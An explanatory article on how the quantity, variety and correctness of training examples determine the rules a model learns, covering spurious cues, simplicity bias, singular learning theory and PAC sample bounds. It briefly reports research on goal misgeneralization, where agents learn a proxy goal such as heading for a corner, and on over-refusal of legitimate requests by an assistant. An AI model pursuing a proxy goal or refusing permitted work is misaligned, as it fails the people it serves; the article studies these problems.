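# Training data as examples of desired behaviour: how size, diversity and quality determine what a model learns

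## Specifying behaviour by example

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. Developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, and an automatic procedure called training searches for a program that reproduces them. The examples are called training data, and the resulting program is called a model. Spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots are all made this way. A model's behaviour, including in situations that no example covered, depends heavily on how many examples the developers collected, how varied they were and whether they were correct.

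### Instructions and examples

A conventional program is a list of instructions. To filter junk mail, a programmer might write a line that moves a message to the junk folder if the sender is unknown and the message mentions a lottery. Anyone who reads that line can predict what the program will do, and if it does the wrong thing, somebody can rewrite the line. To build a learned filter, developers label thousands of old messages "junk" or "not junk" and let training find a rule that sorts them the same way. A rule here is any mapping from inputs to outputs, even one that nobody could put into words.

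*Symbolic Computation in Software Science* (2021) compares training to the much older problem of finding a curve that passes through given points. For example, the formula y = a + bx + cx² passes through the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. Fitting the formula to these points therefore gives y = x², even though no one specified that rule, and at x = 4 the result is 16. The points alone do not determine that value, because if the formula may also contain a cubic term, y = x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through the same three points and gives 22 at x = 4.

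A neural network, the kind of model behind today's AI systems, is a much larger formula of this sort and can have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. When the network makes a mistake on a training example, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the mistake smaller (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that a programmer who writes instructions picks out one particular program, while a developer who supplies a dataset only states a goal and leaves a computer to search many possible programs for one that meets it. He likens the dataset to source code, because it "defines the desirable behavior" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2022), and training to the step that turns source code into a working program. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), engineers at the car-parts maker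 DENSO, took a similar view when writing about safety. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, they wrote that engineers cannot design the weights but can design the training data, which therefore serve indirectly as the missing design specification. They knew of no widely accepted process for doing so.

People use this indirect method because for many tasks nobody can write down the rule. No one can list the conditions under which a grid of pixels shows a pedestrian, but almost anyone can pick out the photographs that do. Good conduct in a chatbot is likewise easier to recognise than to define. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most current methods of alignment, the effort to make an AI system try to do what people want, work by shaping the training data.

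Instructions and examples overlap. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) points out that language models' training text contains many rules, algorithms and descriptions of procedures as well as demonstrations. Chatbots can also follow instructions that users type, but they learn to do so from examples of instructions paired with the outputs developers want. Developers tend to turn even written codes of conduct into examples. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a "constitution", a long statement of how its model Claude should behave and why. Among other uses, Claude draws on it to generate conversations, model answers and rankings of possible answers, which can train later versions. Anthropic reminds readers of the gap between the intention and the result.

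### What the examples look like

The simplest training data are labelled examples, which pair an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "pedestrian". A demonstration is an example of the model giving the desired response, such as a user's question followed by a good reply. With reward, the developers instead let the model produce its own answer and then score it, either by asking people which of several answers they prefer or by checking automatically whether a sum is correct or a piece of code runs. The score does not show what a better answer would have been. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues still count training from human preferences as a way of shaping the data, because it changes what the model effectively learns from.

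Developers train language models on these kinds of data in stages. In pretraining, they use an immense body of text, most of which was not written as an example of how an assistant should behave. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns language and a great deal of general knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen to shape its behaviour. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model.

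Anthropic (2026) says it pretrained Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, on "large, diverse datasets" and then trained it substantially further to make it an effective assistant. The training data included public web pages, public and private datasets, material from users and synthetic data (text that other models wrote).

Training examples of any kind come from a mix of situations, called the training distribution. The mix of situations in which the model is used is the deployment distribution. Kuwajima and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that does 40% of its driving on fine days, 30% on fine nights, 20% on rainy days and 10% on rainy nights. Training data with the same proportions would be representative of that use. If the developers filmed only on fine days, there would be a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the two distributions, and 60% of the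 car's driving would take place in conditions missing from its training data.

Developers usually train a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest, the held-out test set. Because the test examples are new to the model, this catches one that has merely memorised its training examples, but it catches little else. Both parts come from the same source, so the test measures how well the model does on the training distribution. How either part relates to real use remains "unknown", in the words of Kuwajima and colleagues at DENSO, unless the developers simply assume that they are alike. Conditions of use also change over time, so even a good match can become outdated. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) note in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* that a systematic flaw in the collection ends up in both parts, so the model scores better for reproducing it. Kuwajima and colleagues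 propose writing down the expected conditions of use first and collecting test data to match them.

### "Garbage in, garbage out"

Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces the idea behind the old computing saying to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines. People twice asked Babbage whether his machine would give right answers if someone put in wrong figures, and he could not understand what confusion would lead anyone to ask.

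The phrase "garbage in, garbage out" has its earliest known printed use in the *Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper, on 10 November 1957. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) transcribes the article, which describes US Army mathematicians and their new computers. Many books instead credit George Fuechsel, who taught IBM's customers to use its 305 RAMAC computer. In a 2004 blog comment, Fuechsel recalled coming up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959, but then asked, "Did I?" An anonymous editor added the credit to Wikipedia in 2007 without a source, a book repeated it in 2010, and in 2011 Wikipedia cited that book as its source. The newspaper article is older than Fuechsel's course, and nobody knows who coined the phrase.

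In calculation, the saying "garbage in, garbage out" meant that results are "only as reliable as the data you input" (World Wide Words, *Garbage in, garbage out*). A bad input affects only the calculation that uses it. If a clerk types 71 instead of 17, the total is wrong, but the next sum is right because the mistake didn't change how the machine adds.

In a learned model, bad data affects the method itself, because training turns the examples into weights that take part in every later output, including the answers to good questions. Columbia Entrepreneurship's *If Your Data Is Bad, Your Machine Learning Tools Are Useless*, an excerpt from a 2018 article by the data consultant Thomas Redman, notes that bad data can do harm twice, first in training and again when the finished model receives bad inputs. Correcting a bad input fixes one answer, but correcting a bad training example has no effect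 on the model until someone retrains it.

In the 1957 article, the Army specialist William Mellin told the newspaper that if the programmer makes mistakes, the machine will make mistakes. He was talking more about sloppy programming than about wrong figures. His explanation fits this situation fairly well, because training data are more like the program he described than like the clerk's figures.

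"Garbage in, garbage out" is too crude a guide to learning, though. A few random errors among many thousands of labels may barely change the rule a model learns, and a model can also learn the wrong rule from examples that contain no errors.

### Three ways for examples to fail

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of work on training data for language models, still invokes "garbage in, garbage out". It lists factual inaccuracies, grammatical errors and inconsistent formatting as faults that lead a model to make false statements, write less coherently and understand instructions less well. A careful reader could spot any of these in a single example, but other faults are visible only in the collection as a whole.

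Suppose a shop gives a discount to anyone with a student card. A new cashier has to work out the policy from old receipts, each with a note about the customer.

- **Wrong examples.** Some receipts show a discount for friends of the manager, who had no card. The cashier learns to give discounts to people who should not get them.
- **Missing situations.** Every student in the box had a card from the local university. When somebody presents a foreign card, the receipts are all correct and none of them helps. The cashier will do something, but the receipts do not determine what.
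- **Ambiguous examples.** Every customer with a card was under 25, and every customer without one was older. "Has a card" and "is under 25" fit the box equally well, and the cashier may pick up either. The mistake comes to light when a fifty-year-old student reaches the counter.

In the ambiguous box, age is a spurious cue because it correlates with the right answer in the training data, but the answer should not depend on it. Ambiguity is also a kind of gap, since one receipt from an older student would have resolved it. This gap is harder to notice than a missing type of card because the box includes both students and older customers, but no older students.

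Checking the receipts one by one will find only those involving the manager's friends. Even that check is limited where labelling takes expertise, because experts make mistakes too. Geiger and colleagues cite an error rate of about 3–5% among practising radiologists. Redman distinguishes data that are right from "the right data", which cover the whole range of inputs, and says most work on data quality addresses only one of the two.

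Geiger and colleagues also describe a case of ambiguity from research, a 2016 paper that reported a model that could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with very high accuracy. The criminals' photographs were mugshots, and the others came from a professional networking site. People seldom smile in mugshots and usually do in profile pictures, so two critics, Bergstrom and West, argued that the researchers had in effect built a smile detector. This could happen even if every label were correct, and a held-out test would not have revealed it, since the held-out mugshots would have been unsmiling too. Similar faults in deployed products have had worse consequences.

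### A toy case: the assistant that must refuse

We can say exactly what a set of examples determines when the case is small enough to write out in full. An assistant must either answer or refuse each request. Its developers want it to refuse harmful requests and answer all others. Each request has three features that can be present or absent: harmfulness, a weapon word such as "gun" or "knife", and rudeness. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of request.

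| Harmful | Weapon word | Rude | An example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | How do I get a gun past airport security, idiot? | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | Please tell me how to smuggle a knife into a courtroom. | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | Write that fake bank email already, you useless thing. | refuse |
| yes | no | no | Please help me trick my grandmother into revealing her password. | refuse |
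| no | yes | yes | Which knife do I use for bread, dimwit? | answer |
| no | yes | no | When did armies start to use the gun? | answer |
| no | no | yes | Just give me the pancake recipe, moron. | answer |
| no | no | no | Could you suggest a recipe for pancakes? | answer |

A rule for the assistant is a complete column of responses, one for each kind of request. With two possible responses to each of the eight kinds, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. They include "refuse whatever is rude", "refuse everything" and many that no one would think of stating, such as refusing only polite requests about pancakes and rude ones about bread knives. Exactly one rule matches the developers' intention for all eight kinds of request. A fourth feature would give 16 kinds of request and 65,536 rules.

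Unlike the toy, a real model receives text with no list of features, and an intention to do harm is much harder to pick out of a sentence than a weapon word. Developers test real assistants on the same two-sided task. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 600 requests about elections, 300 of them harmful and 300 legitimate. The model responded safely to every harmful request and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. The legitimate half is necessary because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful half.

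Another of the company's tests addresses the problem of the weapon word more directly. It used 61 forbidden requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones on equally sensitive subjects, such as probing a website for weaknesses. The company ran each request ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones.

In the toy case, a demonstration fills in one of the column's eight entries. If the developers show the assistant refusing the polite request about the courtroom, they rule out every column with "answer" in that entry and leave the other seven entries unspecified.

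## Which rules fit the examples, and which one training selects

Suppose that in the toy assistant's demonstrations, every harmful request contains a weapon word and no harmless request does. The demonstrations then include only four of the eight kinds of request: harmful requests with a weapon word and harmless requests without one, each in a rude and a polite version. They fix four of the column's eight entries. Each of the other four can take either value, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 rules fit the data.

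Twelve of those 16 depend on rudeness in some way. The other four ignore it and are easy to put into words.

| Rule | Harmful, no weapon word | Harmless, weapon word |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if harmful | refuse | answer |
| Refuse if a weapon word appears | answer | refuse |
| Refuse if either is true | refuse | refuse |
| Refuse only if both are true | answer | answer |

Each of these rules gives the intended response to every demonstration. But an assistant that followed the second rule would help a user trick a grandmother into revealing her password, and would refuse to discuss bread knives.

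If the developers add a thousand demonstrations of the same four kinds, all 16 rules remain, because each already gives the right response to them. Adding a single refusal of a polite harmful request without a weapon word, such as the one about the grandmother, leaves 8 rules and rules out "refuse if a weapon word appears". Then adding an answer to one polite harmless request with a weapon word, such as the question about when armies started to use the gun, leaves 4. These four give the same response to every polite request and differ only on rude ones. Under one of them, the assistant judges polite requests by their harmfulness and rude requests by whether they mention a weapon, so the spurious cue still determines its response to the kinds of rude request that nobody demonstrated.

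A new example narrows down the rules that fit the earlier examples only if those rules give different answers for it. This is why two examples ruled out more rules here than a thousand did, and why developers want varied data.

Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described learning as eliminating rules that don't fit the examples. The version space is the set of all rules consistent with the examples so far. Mitchell discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy.

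Strict elimination is fragile because one demonstration with the wrong response eliminates the intended rule, and two demonstrations that contradict each other eliminate every rule. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an AI textbook, warns that the version space, the set of rules that fit every example, can easily become empty. Neural network training is less sensitive to such errors because it scores each setting of the weights by its average error on the examples, called the loss, and looks for a setting where the loss is low.

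### Why the examples cannot settle it

All 16 rules fit the original demonstrations equally well. For each kind of request missing from the demonstrations, eight of the rules give a refusal and eight give an answer, so a vote among them would be a tie.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, generalises this tie. If the labels are yes or no, every procedure that learns from labelled examples scores 50% on cases it has not seen, when its score is averaged with equal weight over every possible way of labelling the cases. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which again makes 8 kinds and 256 possible rules about which bowls taste good. Once the learner has tried six kinds, four rules still fit. Whatever it guesses about the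 last two kinds, it is completely right under one of these rules, half right under two and completely wrong under one, so a procedure that bets against the pattern so far does as well on average as one that continues it.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent, on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this goes too far. His average gives every labelling equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the cases we have seen tell us nothing about the rest, so his theorem describes a world in which nobody could learn anything. Wolpert replied that anyone who favours a particular method must first show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he has not justified the equal weights either. They keep the weaker claim that any procedure that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well.

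The weaker claim is enough for the toy case. The demonstrations alone can't determine which of the 16 rules a model learns. That also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on some rules that fit the demonstrations rather than others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that scientists also rely on such a bias when they trust cross-validation, which compares methods by testing them on held-out data, because they are in effect assuming that some rules are more likely than others to be true of the world.

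The textbook distinguishes two forms of bias, restriction and preference. A restriction excludes some rules beforehand. If the developers could tell the learner that rudeness never matters, the original demonstrations would leave only the four rules in the table, and adding the two extra demonstrations would leave only "refuse if harmful". Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend thinking of many learning methods as taking two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules. We can fairly expect such a method only to do as well as possible relative to that set. A preference favours some rules over others without excluding any. Decision trees, for instance, can represent any yes-or-no function of their inputs, but the usual methods for building them favour small trees.

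Large neural networks can represent almost any rule. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) cites a result that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels for n points with d coordinates each. Large networks also reach zero training error on labels that are pure noise. The rule such a network learns therefore depends almost entirely on how training favours some rules that fit the examples over others.

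Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define a task as underspecified to the extent that many of the available models do well on both the training data and the held-out data but give different answers on data from elsewhere. Experiments have found such models by retraining a network from different random starting points. They also point out that no single bias would fix this for every task. A model for recognising birds should go by shape and ignore the colour of the background, but for traffic signs it can make sense to put colour first.

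### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to settle on simple rules, and this simplicity bias is a large part of why they work at all. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use this bias to answer the pessimistic reading of the no free lunch theorem. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Almost all possible labellings have no description much shorter than a full list of the labels, but real datasets compress well.

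Goldblum and colleagues find that neural networks also favour simple patterns. They reshaped tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs, which still favoured the correct labels over random ones. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and even untrained language models with random weights favoured simple continuations. If the world mostly produces simple patterns, a learner with this bias will usually guess well.

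The simplest pattern in the data is often a spurious cue, because a cue can be a single word, a colour or a patch of background. In the toy case, the weapon word is much easier to detect than harm. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) argues that the more complex the task, the more patterns there are that are simpler than the intended rule, and the likelier it is that one of them happens to match the labels. A careful collection of examples can prevent this, but the argument suggests that the problem gets worse as developers attempt harder tasks, such as teaching a subtle rule of conduct rather than how to tell a 0 from a 1.

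The preference can be extreme. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to get the label right. The trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change them. Larger networks and several standard remedies did not help.

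In 2021, Teney and colleagues made a version with four parts and trained five groups of 32 networks on it. Every network used only the digit. When they added a penalty for relying on the same features as other networks in the group, every group included at least one network that used the digit and others that used each of the remaining three parts. Choosing among these networks still required information from outside the training data.

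Speed may be part of the explanation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of network training, that the part of the network that handles the spurious cue learns faster at first whenever βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀. βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the cue and of the intended feature in the input, and α reflects how often the cue goes with the label. If the cue goes with the label 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 11% stronger than the intended feature to be learned faster at first.

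What counts as simple also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, with a newer method called Muon, using images of digits with a spurious pixel added. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, and gradient descent's simplicity bias helped. When the pixel was bright, this bias hurt, and Muon did better because it learned both features at once.

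### When a simpler rule beats a more accurate one

So far, simplicity has only decided between rules that fit the data equally well, as in the joined images, where both halves predicted the label perfectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training can select a simpler rule even if it fits the data worse, so developers may fail to get the rule they intended even when it fits their examples better than any other.

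Their argument uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner that spreads probability over all settings of the weights instead of choosing one. The starting distribution is called the prior. After n examples, the learner multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−n × loss) and rescales the total to 1, which gives the posterior. Settings that fit badly lose probability, and they lose more as examples accumulate.

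In one region of settings, U, the network follows a simple rule that makes occasional mistakes on the training data, such as "refuse if a weapon word appears" when a few demonstrations contradict it. In another region, V, it follows the intended rule, which is more complex and has a lower loss. Each region's share of the posterior depends on how well its best settings fit the data and on how many other settings fit nearly as well.

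Levine gives two small examples of the second factor. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The settings with a loss below some small ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so their share shrinks in proportion to ε to the power 1/2. With two weights and a single best point, the power would normally be 1. But if the loss is a²b², it is zero along the whole lines where either weight is zero, and the power stays at 1/2, with a small logarithmic correction. This power is the *local learning coefficient*, written λ. When λ is low, many settings are nearly as good as the best one, and the theory calls such a solution simple.

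After n examples, only the settings within about 1/n of a region's lowest loss keep much of their probability. They make up roughly n^(−λ) of the prior. Multiplying this by the factor for fit and taking logarithms gives

log probability of a region ≈ −(loss × n) − (λ × log n) + a constant.

Subtracting V's value from U's gives

log odds of U over V ≈ (complexity gap × log n) − (loss gap × n),

where the complexity gap is how much higher λ is in V, and the loss gap is how much higher the loss is in U. The first term favours the simple rule and grows slowly. The second favours the accurate rule and grows in proportion to the number of examples. The learner therefore prefers the simple rule as long as

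n / log n < complexity gap / loss gap.

With a complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000, and n / log n reaches that value near 9,100 examples. With a loss gap of 0.001, the right-hand side is 10,000, which takes about 117,000 examples to reach. The table gives the log odds for different numbers of examples, with positive numbers favouring the simple rule.

| Examples | Loss gap 0.01 | Loss gap 0.001 |
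|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +59 | +68 |
| 10,000 | −8 | +82 |
| 100,000 | −885 | +15 |
| 200,000 | −1,878 | −78 |

These are logarithms, so +59 means odds of more than 10²⁵ to 1. In the right-hand column, the simple rule's lead grows until about 10,000 examples and then begins to shrink, so a developer who watched the first 10,000 examples would see the learner become more confident of the wrong rule.

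The loss gap comes mostly from bias-conflicting examples, in which the spurious cue and the intended feature call for different responses. If one demonstration in a hundred is bias-conflicting and the simple rule incurs about one unit of extra loss on each, the loss gap is 0.01. If one in a thousand is, the gap is 0.001. When the learner switches to the intended rule, the first dataset contains about 91 bias-conflicting examples and the second about 117. So the learner needs roughly a hundred either way, and the switch comes later when they are rarer because it takes a larger dataset to include that many. This calculation holds the complexity gap fixed, though λ also depends on the mix of data.

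The original toy data contains no bias-conflicting examples, and the loss gap is zero. Adding more data therefore keeps strengthening the simpler rule. With a complexity gap of 10, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples multiplies the odds in its favour by 10¹⁰, even though the extra examples eliminate no rules.

The threshold holds only if the learner has a Bayesian posterior, n is large enough for the approximation to hold, and the smaller terms that the formula omits cancel between the two regions. In the first example, a difference of 5 between the omitted terms would move the switch by only about 6%, but nobody knows how large these terms are for a big network. The gaps are invented for illustration. If the argument is right, it applies even to a long and careful specification of good conduct, because a simpler rule could comply with most of a document thousands of pages long. Pepin Lehalleur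 and colleagues add that developers who shrink a finished model to run it on a phone give up some accuracy for simplicity, which also favours the simpler rule.

### From the idealised learner to real training

A similar trade-off follows from data compression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a learner as searching for the shortest description of its data. That description includes a fixed number of bits for the rule, plus extra bits for each label the rule predicts imperfectly. If the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simpler rule but saves 0.01 bits per label, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 100,000 examples.

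Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the intended feature was the digit's shape and its colour was a spurious cue. Across their set-ups, the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch between features correlated at 0.976 with the size at which trained networks switched. This is impressive, but they estimated how complex each rule was from how quickly a network learned it. The predictions therefore relied on a good deal of information about what is easy for networks to learn, and making them from the data alone would be harder. The networks also switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

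In one case from the same experiments, more data made things worse. Some images carried watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, but only in the environments the training data came from. Networks had to memorise many separate patterns to use the watermarks. With a moderate amount of data they relied on the digit, and with more they switched to the watermarks. Adding data moves a learner towards whatever predicts best in the training distribution, which may not be the intended rule.

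Gradient descent adjusts a single setting of the weights from a random starting point, so real training has no posterior. Levine describes Watanabe's theory as exact for Bayesian learning and says that whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way is a central open question. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, gives an informal argument that it does, which is that a simple goal constrains fewer weights, so the settings that produce it fill more of the space and are easier to find. One commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more than the volume of settings. Training stops at the first good solution it reaches, so volume might be a poor predictor of which solution that is.

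Still, some experiments fit the Bayesian picture. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues in which small language-model-style networks first approached a simple solution that generalised, then settled on a more complex one that memorised. Most people would have wanted the simple solution. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to learning from reward in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained an agent to find cheese on a grid, with the cheese in the top-left corner about a third of the time and at a random spot otherwise. The agent first drifted up and left, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each step its performance improved and its estimated λ rose, as the theory predicts.

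In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the theory to steer training. They trained networks to recognise correctly nested brackets, on data that fitted two rules equally well: "the brackets are properly nested" and "there are as many opening as closing brackets". They measured which examples made each solution more complex, then added more of them. Both rules gave the same answer on every added example. In one test, they added strings that are nearly nested but have extra closing brackets at the end. All 100 retrained networks then learned the counting rule, and average accuracy on strings where the two rules give different answers fell from 0.31 to 0.004. Adding different examples raised it to 0.50, though by a mechanism Wang and Murfet had not expected.

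This qualifies the lesson of the toy case. If all the rules that still fit the data agree on a new example, adding it cannot rule any of them out, but it can change which one training selects.

Rare bias-conflicting examples pose a risk even without the Bayesian assumption. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that should go to the cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the corner. They score its performance in each maze from 0 to 1. If the cheese is elsewhere in only one maze in 200, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score can produce that mouse. They prove that this can happen, but whether it does depends on inductive bias. They also prove that training avoids the problem if it concentrates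 on the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score.

Predicting the outcome for an actual network is much harder. Levine reduces a similar problem to one dimension, where an agent is trained to reach a coin that is nearly always at the right-hand end, and asks how likely the agent is to learn "move right" instead. If the agent's choices depend linearly on its inputs, the way the inputs are encoded determines the answer. For ordinary networks, Levine listed the question as open in September 2026, even with just two hidden units and no bias-conflicting examples. The figures of 9,100 and 117,000 are best read as showing how the delay grows as bias-conflicting examples become rarer, not as estimates of how much data a developer should collect.

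### Is the theory worth having?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two objections to this line of work. The first is that developers built today's systems with almost no theory of how data shapes behaviour, so perhaps they can keep relying on testing and correction. The reply is that people also built the early steam engines by tinkering, but fatal accidents followed as engineers raised pressures and temperatures, and making the engines safe came to require thermodynamics. Advanced AI may likewise push the world into conditions far from anything in its training data.

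The comparison makes it plausible that some theory will be necessary, but it isn't evidence that singular learning theory is the right one. The toy case gives a more direct reason to doubt that testing will be enough. A test, like a demonstration, distinguishes two rules only in a situation where they disagree, and someone has to think of that situation first.

The second objection is that the necessary understanding is unattainable, so effort would be better spent on policy and on safeguards around finished models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into simpler components, have already found meaningful structure in large language models, and they suggest that larger models might even be easier to interpret. They also recall that the astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote in 1926 that it seemed hopeless to learn anything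 about the inside of a star. But they accept that it may be impossible to understand models as well as safety requires.

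## How many examples a mathematical guarantee needs

A demonstration rules out only the rules that give the wrong response to it. If developers draw demonstrations at random, a rule that is often wrong will probably fail on one of them before long. Learning theory uses this fact to calculate how many examples are enough to make it very likely that every rule that fits them all is nearly correct.

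Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed the standard that these calculations use. The error of a rule is the probability that it gives the wrong output for a new example from the same source as the training examples. A learner has to find a rule with an error of at most ε, and the probability that it fails must be at most δ. Such a rule is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. If the official will accept a rule that is right 80% of the time, and wants to be 98% sure that the training period produces one, ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.02.

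### Counting the rules

For the toy assistant, let ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Suppose the developers draw requests at random from all eight kinds, in any proportions, and demonstrate the intended response to each.

A rule with an error rate above 5% has less than a 95% chance of matching a random demonstration. Its chance of matching all of m independent demonstrations is below 0.95 to the power m, which is about 0.6% for 100 demonstrations and 0.003% for 203.

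There may be many bad rules, though, and any one of them could get lucky. The probability that at least one survives is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If |H| is the number of candidate rules, this sum is at most |H| × (1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε), the sum stays below δ as long as

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With 256 rules, this is 20 × (5.55 + 4.61), or about 203 examples. Angluin and Laird give this proof and credit a more general version to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. The same four proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any efficient method of finding a nearly minimal rule that fits the data also learns efficiently.

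The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. Adding a fourth feature to the toy case multiplies the number of rules by 256, to 65,536, but raises the requirement only from 203 examples to 314. Reducing the risk of failure from 1% to 0.01% requires another 92 examples.

The proof also makes no use of inductive bias. Whichever surviving rule training selects is probably nearly right. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because that theorem is about cases the learner has not seen, while the PAC guarantee covers seen and unseen cases together. When every possible rule is a candidate, the guarantee means little more than that the learner has seen nearly every case it will meet. After 203 random demonstrations, the developers have almost certainly included every kind of request that makes up more than 5% of the total.

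This requires many more examples as the number of features grows. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million kinds of request, and the formula gives 14.5 million examples. If the developers instead allow only rules that refuse when certain features are present and certain others are absent, there are about 3²⁰ possible rules, and 530 examples are enough. The reduction comes entirely from restricting the rules, and this version of the guarantee holds only if one of the permitted rules is correct.

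### When no rule fits perfectly

Often none of the candidate rules is correct. The intended rule may depend on something the features don't capture, such as the user's tone. The developers then can't discard a rule for a single mistake, and have to compare how often each rule is wrong.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how misleading a sample can be. The probability that a rule's error rate on m examples differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Adding this up over all the rules gives

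m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²),

which is about 2,170 examples for the toy case. With that many, the measured error of all 256 rules is probably within 5 percentage points of the truth. The rule that does best on the examples is then at most 10 points worse than the best rule available.

| ε | Examples needed if some rule is perfect | Examples needed if none has to be |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 203 | 2,170 |
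| 1% | 1,015 | 54,200 |
| 0.1% | 10,150 | 5.4 million |

The number of examples needed now grows with 1/ε² because telling two error rates apart is harder than catching a first mistake. A rule that is wrong 5% of the time takes 20 examples on average to make its first error, which is enough to distinguish it from a rule that is never wrong. To distinguish a rule that is wrong 30% of the time from one that is wrong 35% of the time, the developers have to estimate both rates. After 100 examples, each estimate is typically off by about 5 points by chance, as much as the difference between the two rates. This random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

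### Infinitely many rules

Counting the rules doesn't work when there are infinitely many. Suppose the assistant gives each request a harm score and refuses if the score is above some threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but they are not very flexible. A threshold can be chosen to refuse or answer any single request, but no threshold refuses one request and answers another with a higher score.

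The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures this flexibility. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) define it as the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the thresholds and 8 for the 256 rules of the toy case, which include every way of responding to the eight kinds of request. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues brought this measure into PAC learning. If d is the VC dimension, one version of the resulting bound, which *Sharpening Occam's Razor* states, is that

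(4/ε) × (d × log(12/ε) + log(2/δ))

examples are enough. With logarithms to base 2, this gives about 1,240 examples for the thresholds. For the toy rules it gives about 5,670, far more than the 203 from counting, so it is worth using only where counting is impossible or wasteful.

But Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues prove in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that if a method has to work for any distribution of examples, the number it needs grows at least in proportion to d/ε. If d is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough.

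### When some labels are wrong

Since a single wrong label can eliminate the intended rule, Angluin and Laird analyse a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. They assume that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the other labels and of the example.

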